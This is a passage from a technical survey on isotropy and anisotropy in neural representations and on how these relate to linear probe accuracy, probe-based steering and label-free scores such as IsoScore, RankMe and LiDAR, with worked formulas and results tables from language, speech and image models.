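The information a probe reads can also lie in high-variance directions. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) reports that a single high-variance dimension is enough to perform some tasks after a model has been fine-tuned on them. This is consistent with the multilingual result because fine-tuning changes both the spectrum and where the label information lies in it. Classification training can stretch the cloud of representations along the direction that separates the classes until that direction dominates the variance, as in the experiment of Mickus and colleagues.

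BLOOM and Qwen3 were not trained to classify languages, so no classification objective pushed language identity into their top directions. Whether removing a dominant direction will hurt a probe therefore depends partly on the objective of the model's last training stage. A result from a fine-tuned classifier is poor evidence about a frozen pretrained model, and vice versa.

A property can need few dimensions without lying in the dominant ones. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace in which a probe could recover a linguistic label, without ranking directions by variance. For each size $k$, they trained a projection to $k$ dimensions together with a small neural network that predicted the label, and took the smallest $k$ whose accuracy came within five percentage points of the best.

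In layer 8 of BERT, seven of 768 dimensions were enough for 88% accuracy on 45 part-of-speech tags. Five were enough for 90% accuracy on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words. A control task with arbitrary labels for each word needed 256 dimensions to reach 75%. Hernandez and Andreas point out that anisotropy can't explain the low dimension, because the control task used the same vectors and needed many more dimensions. Their classifier was nonlinear, though linear ones did only slightly worse.

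These subspaces also did not line up with single coordinates. Hernandez and Andreas zeroed coordinates of BERT's vectors one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt accuracy least, and had to keep more than half of the coordinates to preserve accuracy. This count is an upper bound on the number needed, since a greedy search can miss a smaller set. Still, the result looks very different from a fine-tuned model in which one dimension is enough for the task, and it means that deleting an outlier dimension would probably reduce a part-of-speech probe's accuracy only slightly.

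### A frozen Mamba model

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 for Mamba-130M, which might seem to leave a probe nothing to work with. The model processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary called its state. Wagh and Singh froze the model, extracted sentence vectors in several ways, and trained a small neural network on each kind. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

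Probes on the raw final state had a Matthews correlation of exactly 0 on CoLA in all three runs, where 0 means uninformative predictions and 1 means perfect ones. After ten passes through the training data, the probe labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. Wagh and Singh conclude that the vectors are so alike that the probe's input is effectively constant.

Their other results make this explanation hard to accept. The table shows the probe scores next to average cosine similarities from a separate set of sentence pairs. RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, is the reference.

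| Sentence vector | Average cosine | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, raw final state | 0.9992 | 79.0% | 0.000 |
| Mamba, output at the end of each 32-token patch | 0.9999 | 80.5% | 0.246 |
| Mamba, average of all outputs | 0.9966 | 84.4% | 0.253 |
| RoBERTa, first token | 0.9985 | 82.8% | 0.265 |
| RoBERTa, average of all tokens | 0.9839 | 87.7% | 0.475 |

A constant input could not give 79% accuracy on film reviews, even allowing for the fact that the SST-2 figures come from one run each. And the patch outputs had the higher cosine similarity of 0.9999 in this table, but their CoLA score was about as good as that of RoBERTa's first token. So the cosine doesn't separate the vectors that failed from those that worked. (The value for the raw state itself is 0.9999 in the paper's text and 0.9992 in its results for sentence pairs.)

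At an average cosine of 0.9999, the unit vectors differ from their mean by about 1% of their length. These differences are small but not negligible, and subtracting the mean would isolate them. The probe's first layer instead normalised each vector across its own coordinates, which leaves in place the component that all sentences share. This shared component slows gradient descent, as in the earlier example of a large mean. CoLA is also difficult for every frozen model in the table, so a badly conditioned fit could easily produce only the majority answer on CoLA and still succeed on an easier task like sentiment.

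The study does not include a centred, standardised linear probe on the raw state, which could help to show whether information is really missing.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that finds a property in low-variance directions may be reading something that the model itself ignores. Emneby and colleagues give a reason to expect this from unpenalised probes. Because the principal coordinates are uncorrelated, the fit splits into a separate problem for each direction, with the solution

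$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\mu_i + \lambda} ,$$

where $c_i$ is the sample covariance between coordinate $i$ and the target. If the true covariance is zero, chance still produces a $c_i$ of about $\sigma_f\sqrt{\mu_i/N}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. The typical weight on an irrelevant direction is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sqrt{N}}\,\frac{\sqrt{\mu_i}}{\mu_i + \lambda} .$$

Without a penalty, this grows without bound as $\mu_i$ approaches zero, but a penalty makes it largest along directions whose variance equals $\lambda$. The table applies the formula to three irrelevant directions and scales each column so that its largest weight is 1.

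| Variance of the direction | No penalty | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| 1.25 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 25,570 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 1 |

A very strong penalty thus replaces one kind of noise with another, because the probe's direction then follows the sample covariances, which are noisiest where the variance is largest. This probably helps explain why steering along the probe's direction works best at a moderate penalty.

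The experiment on Llama-2-7B produced the middle penalty and the largest variance in the table. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to predict the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 from the layer 8 hidden state at the last token of each name. They then took two people, replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with the other's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match the other person's. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to make such swaps succeed.

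| Direction | Probe error | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 1.25 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe had the lowest error on its training data, but swapping along its direction did no better than leaving the model alone. Swapping along the ridge direction roughly halved the error. That direction had little weight on the top principal component, whose variance was 25,570, so it was not simply a high-variance direction. The comparison favours ridge somewhat, because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its success in these same swaps.

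The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on held-out people, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Ordinary least squares should produce a jump like the first with 6,400 training examples and 4,096 dimensions. The expected training error is $\sigma^2(1 - d/N)$, so a training error of 0.05 implies a $\sigma^2$ of about 0.14. The earlier formula for Gaussian vectors then gives a test error of about 0.39.

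That estimate also suggests that an unpenalised probe with unlimited data would have an error near 0.14, half that of the ridge probe. If so, the low-variance directions contain information about birth year that the ridge probe loses. Emneby and colleagues found that 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components had covariances with birth year within three standard errors of zero, but thousands of correlations too small to detect individually can still improve a prediction when combined.

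Emneby and colleagues' other experiment uses a small transformer trained on the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process driven by an unobserved state. The best predictor has to track the probabilities of the three possible states, and the probes were trained to recover these probabilities. The experiment has no sampling noise because it includes every sequence of up to eight symbols, leaving no larger population to generalise to. The unpenalised probe was again more accurate than the ridge probe but useless for steering, with an error of 0.214 after interventions against 0.002 for ridge. Even when some sequences were held out, its error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, so held-out accuracy did not reveal the steering failure.

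In this case a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. But a direction's contribution to the variation in the probe's output is its squared weight times its variance. By the published figures, this direction contributed less than a billionth of that variation, so the probe was almost certainly reading the probabilities from other directions. The direction's large weight still spoils steering, because the smallest edit that changes the probe's output follows the largest weights. A tiny change to the hidden state can therefore produce the desired probe output without changing the model's behaviour.

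The same issue affects the Llama result. Swapping two people's coordinates typically moved the hidden state by 0.2 units along the unpenalised direction and by 2.8 along the ridge direction. Emneby and colleagues partly answer this objection by letting DAS search the 100 principal components with the largest unpenalised weights. It found no direction that changed the predicted decade, but those components held only 35% of the squared weight. The experiments are good evidence against steering with an unpenalised probe's weights, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use what such a probe reads. They also cover only one language model and numerical targets, whereas most probes are classifiers.

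Deleting a subspace tests more directly whether a model uses it. Hernandez and Andreas removed from BERT's last layer either the three dimensions that best distinguished kinds of verb or the four that best distinguished kinds of noun. They then had BERT fill in a missing word in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Removing the verb dimensions made BERT worse at choosing between singular and plural verbs but had little effect on its choice of nouns. Removing the noun dimensions had the opposite effect, though BERT still gave nouns a total probability of 0.82 where a noun belonged, compared with 0.85 before. Each subspace therefore had a specific role in the model, even though it made up less than 1% of the dimensions and regardless of its share of the variance.

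Any information about language identity that the later layers use has to pass through the hidden states of the middle layers. Qwen3-8B predicts French text well, with a perplexity of 8.8 (roughly as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely tokens), which would hardly be possible if the middle layers had lost that information. If the top two directions carry no usable trace of the language, the information must lie in the directions that hold the remaining 2% of the variance. This isn't a proof, because a linear probe could miss a nonlinear trace in the top two directions, and Holmström and colleagues did not delete either subspace to check.

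### How much of the variance a property accounts for

A researcher can also turn the probe around and predict the representation from the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, propose this as one of three diagnostics. Their worry is that a wide enough set of random nonlinear features allows a linear probe to recover almost any smooth property of the input, so high accuracy alone says little about how a model organises its representations. The diagnostics are:

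- **Reverse predictivity.** This is the share of the representation's total variance that a linear regression on the known properties explains. With $r$ independent properties, it can't exceed the share held by the top $r$ principal components, so the paper also reports it as a fraction of that ceiling.
- **Spectral concentration.** This asks how well the properties predict the top $r$ principal coordinates after each has been rescaled to variance 1. It shows whether the leading directions follow the properties, regardless of how much variance those directions have.
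- **Transfer.** A probe trained under one condition should still work under another in which the same properties vary.

A simple case shows how far the first diagnostic can part from probe accuracy. Let the representation consist of $k$ properties with variance 1 and $M$ unrelated coordinates with variance $s^2$. A probe recovers the properties perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only

$$\frac{k}{k + s^2 M} ,$$

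which approaches zero as $M$ grows.

In a simulation with two properties and 1,024 features, probes had an $R^2$ of 1.00 on an untrained network and on two trained ones. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a network trained to report the properties, and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay raised reverse predictivity because reading a property from a low-variance direction takes large weights. If so, the penalty that makes low-variance directions hard for a probe to use can also move a property into high-variance directions when it is applied during training.

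The tests of the diagnostics covered only image encoders, namely six vision transformers from the DINOv3, DINOv2, DeiT and CLIP families and a convolutional network for comparison. On drawn scenes with known object positions, a linear probe on DINOv3-B/16 had an average $R^2$ of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the representation's variance, compared with 2% for an untrained copy of the encoder. Probes trained on one drawing style had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true positions when tested on another style, compared with 0.91 when tested on the same style. Among the DINOv3 models, the largest had a higher probe score than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse predictivity (0.17 against 0.26).

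A ridge penalty can also hide information from a probe. With a fixed penalty, probes on the untrained encoder had an average $R^2$ of 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised this to 0.66, because the fixed value had been too strong for the encoder's low-variance features.

That paper does not apply these diagnostics to a language model, but the multilingual results allow a rough estimate for Qwen3-8B. If language identity is unrelated to the two directions that hold 98% of the model's variance, it can explain at most about 2% of the total. The ceiling for ten languages is at least 98%, so language identity would score very low on either version of reverse predictivity, even though a probe reads it with at least 96% accuracy and the model very probably uses it.

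## Whether isotropy scores predict probe accuracy

An isotropy score can be computed without labels, so it would save a lot of work if it predicted which layer or model would suit a probe best. The experiments on language identity are discouraging, since probes scored at least 96% in models with very different spectra. A score might still help with properties that are harder for a probe to detect. Several studies have tested this by correlating a score with accuracy, leaving the representations unchanged.

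Some of these studies compare the layers of one model, while others compare checkpoints from one training run or models trained separately. The accuracy they report may be that of a probe, a fine-tuned model or the model's own output, and only probe accuracy bears directly on the question.

### Phones and speakers in speech models

The most direct test comes from speech research. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared layers within six models trained on unlabelled recordings. Five of the models (HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, WavLM, WavLM+ and data2vec) have 12 transformer layers and 768 dimensions. The sixth, CPC-big, has four recurrent layers and 512 dimensions. For comparison, they included untrained copies of HuBERT and CPC-big and a standard set of acoustic features.

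Each model turns a recording into one vector per frame, with frames 10 or 20 milliseconds apart. For every layer, Mohamed and colleagues trained logistic probes to identify either the phone (one of 39 speech sounds) or the speaker (one of 40) from a single frame. They trained the phone probes on half of the speakers and tested them on the other half. For the speaker probes, they split each person's utterances into training and test sets. They computed IsoScore from 250,000 random frames, which is plenty for vectors of this size.

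The next table gives the rank correlations across layers. A centroid is the average vector of all frames with the same label.

| Geometry score | Accuracy | Within trained models | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoScore of all frames | Phones | Positive in HuBERT and WavLM only | Positive |
| IsoScore of all frames | Speakers | Negative in HuBERT and WavLM only | Not significant |
| Isotropy of phone centroids | Phones | 0.69 to 0.90 in all six | 0.94 |
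| Isotropy of speaker centroids | Speakers | Significant in wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec only | Not significant |
| Orthogonality of phone and speaker centroids | Phones | 0.54 to 0.78 in transformers, 1.0 in CPC-big | 0.54 |

The label-free score, IsoScore of all frames, was a poor predictor of probe accuracy. It had no significant relation to phone accuracy in four of the six models, and in the other two its relations to phone and speaker accuracy had opposite signs. Training didn't clearly change the score. IsoScores ranged from almost 0 to 0.18, and the untrained HuBERT had values comparable to those of the trained models.

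The correlation of 0.94 is impressive, but the score behind it uses labels, because nobody can compute phone centroids without knowing the phones. Mohamed and colleagues remove the centroids' principal directions one at a time, strongest first, and record how much variance remains. If $p_k$ is the share of the centroids' variance along direction $k$, the area under the resulting curve is

$$\sum_k p_k\Big(1 - \sum_{j \le k} p_j\Big) = \sum_{k<j} p_k p_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}\right).$$

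This is PR on another scale, which is why they found a rank correlation of exactly 1 between their score and IsoScore multiplied by the dimension.

A high PR among centroids helps a phone probe because it keeps phones from crowding together. If 39 centroids with a fixed total variance form a regular simplex, with a PR of 38, each is about 16 times as far from its nearest neighbour as it would be if they were evenly spaced along a line. But the score doesn't measure how widely frames scatter around their centroids, which also affects a probe's accuracy. One person's frames vary a great deal because they contain different phones, which may be why the same score worked badly for speakers.

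Pooling also inflates the figure of 0.94, because the pool includes the untrained models, whose phone centroids were much less isotropic and whose phone accuracy was much lower. Part of the figure therefore reflects the difference between trained and untrained models, not differences between layers.

### One ranking for two tasks

A label-free score ranks a model's layers in the same order for every probing task. If probe accuracy peaks at a late layer for phones and at an early one for speakers, the layer with the best score can be the right choice for at most one of the two tasks.

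The same reasoning limits the correlations. A rank correlation is an ordinary correlation between ranks, so the three correlations among a score and two accuracies have to be mutually consistent. If the accuracies have a rank correlation of $\rho$ with each other, and the score has a correlation of at least $r$ with both, then

$$r \le \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}} .$$

For two unrelated tasks ($\rho = 0$), no score computed without the labels can have a correlation above 0.71 with probe accuracy on both. The limit falls to 0.32 for $\rho = -0.8$ and to zero for exactly opposite tasks. It applies to any isotropy formula, but not to the phone-centroid score, which changes with the labels.

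A label-free score could still predict average accuracy over many tasks, which is closer to the purpose of the theorems about unknown tasks. But most people who train a probe want to know about one property, and the average may not be close to the probe's accuracy on that property.

### Image encoders and collapse

Much of the hope for label-free scores comes from image encoders trained without labels. These encoders can partly collapse onto a few directions, which may not show in the training loss. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed using effective rank, computed from singular values, as a warning sign. They trained 110 encoders with five methods and tested linear probes on ImageNet and ten other datasets.

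Among encoders trained by the same method, a higher effective rank usually went with higher probe accuracy. Results were similar when the probe was a small neural network or a nearest-neighbour classifier. However, Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. On a dataset of car models, for example, the most accurate encoder trained with the VICReg method did not have the highest rank. They also advise against comparing ranks between training methods, because other things also affect accuracy.

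RankMe measured rank and accuracy on different vectors. It trained probes on the encoder's output but computed rank from the output of a projector, a small network that follows the encoder during training and that users then discard. This approach is reasonable for detecting a failed training run, but it provides little evidence about how the spectrum of a probe's inputs affects the fit.

Garrido and colleagues motivate RankMe with Cover's theorem, which implies that a linear classifier can fit more labellings of the training data when its inputs span more dimensions. That argument concerns exact rank, and an invertible linear map can flatten a representation's spectrum and raise its effective rank without changing its exact rank. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the flatter of two full-rank representations. The more likely explanation for their results is that low rank indicates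 lost information.

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, found that effective rank was less reliable for I-JEPA, a method that trains an encoder to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image. Rank rose early in training and then fell quickly. Probe accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank, so choosing a checkpoint by rank would have missed the most accurate one.

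Their alternative treats each image as a class of its own, with altered copies of the image as its members. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the image averages and $\Sigma_w$ the average covariance among copies of one image. LiDAR is the effective rank of

$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2} ,$$

computed from its eigenvalues. A direction counts for little if copies of the same image differ along it as much as different images do. Apart from a small constant added to $\Sigma_w$, these eigenvalues stay the same when an invertible matrix multiplies every vector. LiDAR therefore shares the invariance of an unpenalised probe, which IsoScore and RankMe lack.

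The table shows how well each score ranked I-JEPA encoders by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. The numbers are Kendall's τ, the share of encoder pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The middle column shows RankMe computed on altered images, using the same one of I-JEPA's two encoders as LiDAR.

| Setting varied | RankMe | RankMe, altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
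| Learning rate | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Weight decay | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Size of the hidden regions | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Size of the visible region | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| All of the above | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

A τ of 0.29 means that RankMe ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder with the highest RankMe had a probe accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 67.9% for the encoder with the highest LiDAR and 70.6% for the best one available. But the middle column suggests that most of LiDAR's advantage comes from measuring different vectors rather than from its formula. With altered images, the encoder with the highest RankMe also reached 67.9%, and RankMe did better than LiDAR when the settings were random.

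### Condition number and other scores

Tsitsulin and colleagues also tested the condition number, the score most closely tied to how hard a probe is to fit. Their first experiment compared image classifiers that others had trained with labels. They used each classifier's own test accuracy rather than a probe's, although the last step of such a classifier resembles a linear probe.

Across more than 30 classifiers measured on training images, accuracy correlated significantly with the condition number, the decay exponent and NESum (total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue), but not with RankMe. Across more than 1,000 classifiers measured on validation images, many correlations dropped almost to zero. NESum still correlated significantly with accuracy, but the condition number and RankMe did not. The change could reflect the wider range of models, but the sample may also have been too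 small. ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000 images, fewer than the 65,536 vectors needed to estimate the condition number to within 5% of its full-sample value.

Their second experiment used DeepWalk, which gives each node of a network a vector based on its connections. They deleted connections from nine networks, either at random or in a way that kept every node connected to the rest, and measured how well a classifier could predict the nodes' labels. The average rank correlations with accuracy were:

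| Score | Random deletion | Deletion that keeps the network connected |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 0.53 | −0.43 |
| RankMe | 0.45 | −0.47 |
| NESum | 0.49 | −0.71 |
| Coherence | 0.95 | 0.99 |

For three of these scores, the correlation with accuracy changed sign depending on the deletion method. Taken literally, the condition number's correlation of 0.53 would mean that worse conditioning went with higher accuracy. The published values may be for its inverse, since they have the same sign as RankMe's in 15 of the 18 combinations of network and deletion method, and the condition number and RankMe should usually move in opposite directions. The change of sign between deletion methods is a problem under either reading.

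Coherence, the best score in this experiment, was much more consistent. It measures how closely the singular vectors line up with individual examples or coordinates. It doesn't use the singular values, so it isn't a measure of isotropy.

### Separately trained language models

The most thorough comparison for language models is by Kulkarni and colleagues, who trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size, learning rate, final learning rate and weight decay. All five of their sweeps include the same baseline, so there may be closer to 84 distinct configurations.

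They measured the model's own loss instead of training probes. They did this on text similar to its training data and on programming code, before and after reducing the precision of its weights. They also measured its loss after fine-tuning on Python code or mathematical web pages. The table shows the scores' rank correlations with loss on the text similar to the training data, where a negative value means that a higher score went with lower loss.

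| Score | Unadjusted | Adjusted for model size and tokens | Adjusted for all training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding matrix, effective rank | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Unembedding matrix, average cosine | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Unembedding matrix, partition-function ratio | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Last hidden states, effective rank | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Last hidden states, average cosine | 0.39 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

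Before any adjustment, models whose hidden states had a higher effective rank also had a higher loss, the opposite of what an advocate of isotropy would expect. This correlation disappears after a linear adjustment for model size and training tokens, so it probably arose because small models had both a high loss and a high rank relative to their dimension. However, subtracting the loss predicted by a fitted scaling law instead leaves the correlation at 0.73, which is hard to reconcile with the linear result unless the fitted law described these models poorly.

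The entropy version of IsoScore, applied to the unembedding matrix, did no better. Its correlation with loss went from −0.28 to 0.02 after adjustment for all training settings. None of the scores in the table explained more than an extra 3% of the variance in this loss once a regression included model size, compute and tokens. The largest gain on any task was 7%, from using the effective rank of hidden states to predict loss after fine-tuning on Python code. The gain was 3% for mathematical text.

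Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that isotropy scores mainly reflect training choices. Larger batches steadily raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, but the loss fell and then rose. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, yet the smallest models did best with weak decay. Ending training with a higher learning rate raised the rank and made the loss worse. As a result, models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. The effect of more training data is less clear, because the researchers increased the batch size along with it.

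Kulkarni and colleagues also looked at checkpoints within single runs. Small models in the Pythia family get worse towards the end of training, and earlier work had attributed this to a falling effective rank in the unembedding matrix. In Pythia-14M, the decline and the fall in rank do occur together. Kulkarni and colleagues then trained a model with the same size and configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and it showed neither. Another version, trained on fewer tokens with a small batch, had a much lower rank but no late rise in loss, so low rank is not enough to cause the decline.

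These results are good evidence against using the scores to choose between language models. They are weaker evidence about probing, because a model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token rather than how well a probe can predict a chosen property from its representations. The hidden-state scores also cover only the last layer, where they varied little between training settings.

### Layers of language models

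Comparisons between layers are more relevant to someone choosing which layer to probe. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from MTEB, a standard collection of tests for text embeddings. The models included Mamba as well as transformers such as Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

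MTEB scores only partly reflect probe accuracy. MTEB's classification tasks are scored by fitting a logistic regression to the embeddings, but its clustering and reranking tasks depend on distances between embeddings. A layer's average MTEB score can therefore improve through changes in distance that wouldn't affect a trained linear probe.

Skean and colleagues relate layer quality to several scores, most of them based on the entropy of squared singular values. For prompt entropy, they compute this from the tokens within one text. For dataset entropy, they average the tokens of each text and then compare texts. (They also give a theorem that effective rank is at most the exponential of this entropy. With the usual singular-value definition of effective rank, which they cite, the inequality should run the other way. Singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.75, but the exponential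 of their entropy is 1.38.)

Prompt entropy is an odd choice for predicting a probe's accuracy, because it measures how much token vectors vary within one text, while the probe compares vectors from different texts. The tokens in each text could have nearly identical vectors even if the texts were far apart. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that a first-token vector with a very large norm can also push this entropy close to zero, regardless of the other tokens' vectors.

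*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between the prompt entropy of Llama 3's layers and performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The paper calls this strongly negative, but it accounts for only 18% of the variance. MMLU accuracy is also a different measure from probe accuracy. And since entropy is lowest in the middle of many models, where embeddings also tend to work best, a negative correlation could appear even if entropy and performance had no effect on each other.

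### Forecasting models

In *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that it is. They applied five pretrained transformers to 12 real and 10 synthetic datasets and compared isotropy in the last layer with the models' own forecasting error. They used no probes, so their results don't show whether isotropy predicts probe accuracy.

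Their isotropy score is an adjusted cosine similarity. They sort a model's vectors into clusters, subtract each cluster's mean and average the cosines between different tokens, treating values near zero as isotropic. But subtracting the mean is enough to bring the average cosine close to zero for most sets of vectors, however unevenly their variance is spread across directions. In one of the datasets, a single principal direction held at least 80% of the variance at every layer of three models, and the other two models needed only two and four directions to reach that share. The vectors as a whole were therefore extremely anisotropic, even where the adjusted cosine was nearly zero.

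The main text supports the claim with pairs of results and gives no overall correlation. In one pair, the Moirai model had a cosine of 0.002 and an error of 0.006 on car sales, and a cosine of 0.193 and an error of 0.126 on grocery sales. Other results fit the claim less well. The next table shows results for Chronos-T5 on two synthetic datasets, with different amounts of past data.

| Dataset | Past values given | Adjusted cosine (size) | Forecasting error |
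|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | 500 | 0.0008 | 0.000007 |
| Seasonal | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0793 |
| Linear | 500 | 0.2474 | 0.000025 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.0644 | 0.000009 |

Within each dataset, the smaller cosine goes with the smaller error. But for the seasonal data, a change of 0.0003 in the cosine accompanied a 12,000-fold increase in error. The linear data with the largest cosine had an error about 3,000 times smaller than the seasonal data with a cosine of 0.0011, so the score can't be used to predict the error on a new dataset.

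Shelim and colleagues also trained a small transformer and found that both the cosine and the error were low for a linear series and higher for random noise. No model can predict random noise well, however isotropic its vectors are. The noise may therefore have raised the cosine and the error separately, just as the mixture of easy and hard question sets produced part of the correlation in *Isotropy Cliffs*.

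### What else can produce a correlation

Depth is the most obvious confounder when a study compares layers. Suppose an isotropy score correlates with depth at 0.9 and a probe's accuracy correlates with depth at 0.8. Even if the score and accuracy have no other connection, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With 12 layers, any rank correlation beyond about 0.59 is significant under a standard test.

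That test assumes that the layers are independent, but each layer adds a fairly small update to the previous one, so neighbouring layers are alike. Correlations between smooth curves vary much more by chance than correlations between independent points. The standard deviation of chance correlations is about 0.30 for 12 independent pairs of values and about 0.49 for two long, unrelated random walks. A correlation of 0.7 across the layers of one model is therefore weaker evidence than the test suggests.

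Having few layers makes this worse. For example, Mohamed and colleagues found a perfect correlation for CPC-big across four layers, but two random orderings of four layers have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

A dominant direction can further reduce the number of useful comparisons. When massive activations keep IsoScore very low throughout the middle layers, a correlation over 32 layers mostly compares those layers with the rest. Anisotropy will then seem to help with any property for which probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers, and to hurt with any for which it peaks near the input or output.

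Probe settings can also create a correlation between isotropy scores and probe accuracy. With the same penalty at every layer, accuracy can fall because a layer's vectors are short or because the property lies along low-variance directions, even if no information is missing. Only the second effect results from anisotropy, and researchers can't distinguish the two if they use one setting throughout. Mohamed and colleagues describe their probes only as logistic regression and don't mention a penalty or standardisation.

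The comparison also fails when probe accuracy is close to perfect at every layer, as it was for language identity, because there is almost no variation for a score to predict.

### A controlled test for language models

A test that could settle the question must measure the information in a layer separately from how easy it is to fit a probe. It would use about 30 models from several families and perhaps 20 properties that probes predict best at different depths. Models with hidden sizes around 768 would be the most practical. With 20,000 independent labelled examples, fitting an unpenalised regression on 768 Gaussian dimensions increases prediction error by only about 4% of the noise variance, so the result is close to the best a linear probe can do.

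For every layer and property, the researchers would fit each of these probes on the same vectors:

- an unpenalised regression on the full sample, to estimate how much linearly readable information the layer holds
- a ridge probe with a penalty tuned on validation data, at sample sizes from 100 to 20,000
- a ridge probe with the same fixed penalty for every layer, at the same sample sizes

Researchers testing this would compute the participation ratio (PR) and the condition number on a separate set of unlabelled texts, using the same token positions and preprocessing as the probes. They would then recompute both scores without starting tokens and without the top few directions. Adding a score that uses labels, such as the PR of the class centroids, would show how much information about the task improves the prediction of probe accuracy.

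The analysis should treat the model as the unit, because layers within a model are not independent. A first regression would predict accuracy from relative depth, average vector length, model family and the property being probed. A second would add an isotropy score to test whether it improves predictions for model families held out of the fitting. Researchers could check for an effect of depth by pairing each model's accuracies with another model's isotropy scores at the same relative depths. If the mismatched scores predict accuracy just as well, the correlation comes from depth.

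Thirty models would be enough to detect a moderate effect. If chance correlations within a model have a standard deviation of 0.49, their average over 30 independent models has a standard error of 0.09. An average correlation of 0.2 would then be distinguishable from chance. Models from the same family would provide less information, because they are not fully independent.

The results would mean different things depending on which probes the score predicts:

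| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The score predicts accuracy only with the fixed penalty | The penalty doesn't suit the layer, and tuning solves the problem |
| It also predicts accuracy with a tuned penalty, but only in small samples | Anisotropy makes the property harder to learn from few examples |
| It predicts the unpenalised result on the full sample | The score follows the information in the layer, since the spectrum can't limit this probe |
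| Its sign differs between properties | No general ranking of layers by isotropy will work |

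## What happens when isotropy is raised, lowered or used to choose layers

Comparing existing layers or models can't show the effect of changing their isotropy, so some researchers have changed it directly, either by transforming the vectors of a trained model or by adding a penalty during training. Others leave the vectors alone and use isotropy to choose which layers to give a classifier. These methods also change other things, such as how fast a classifier learns, so the experiments rarely isolate the effect of isotropy.

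### Removing the mean and the top directions

Mu and Viswanath process word vectors in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean of all the word vectors from each one.
2. Find the principal directions of the centred vectors.
3. Subtract each vector's component along the top $D$ directions.

They suggest a $D$ of about $d/100$, or three for 300-dimensional vectors. (Their printed formula applies step 3 to the uncentred vector, which leaves a constant offset along the removed directions but no variance.)

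Many of their tests compare words by cosine similarity, without fitting a model. On seven sets of word pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and human judgements rose by an average of 1.0 point for word2vec and 2.4 points for GloVe, on a scale where 100 is perfect. GloVe's correlation fell on one set, from 77.0 to 74.4. They also represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, and the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity rose from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe, but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for word2vec.

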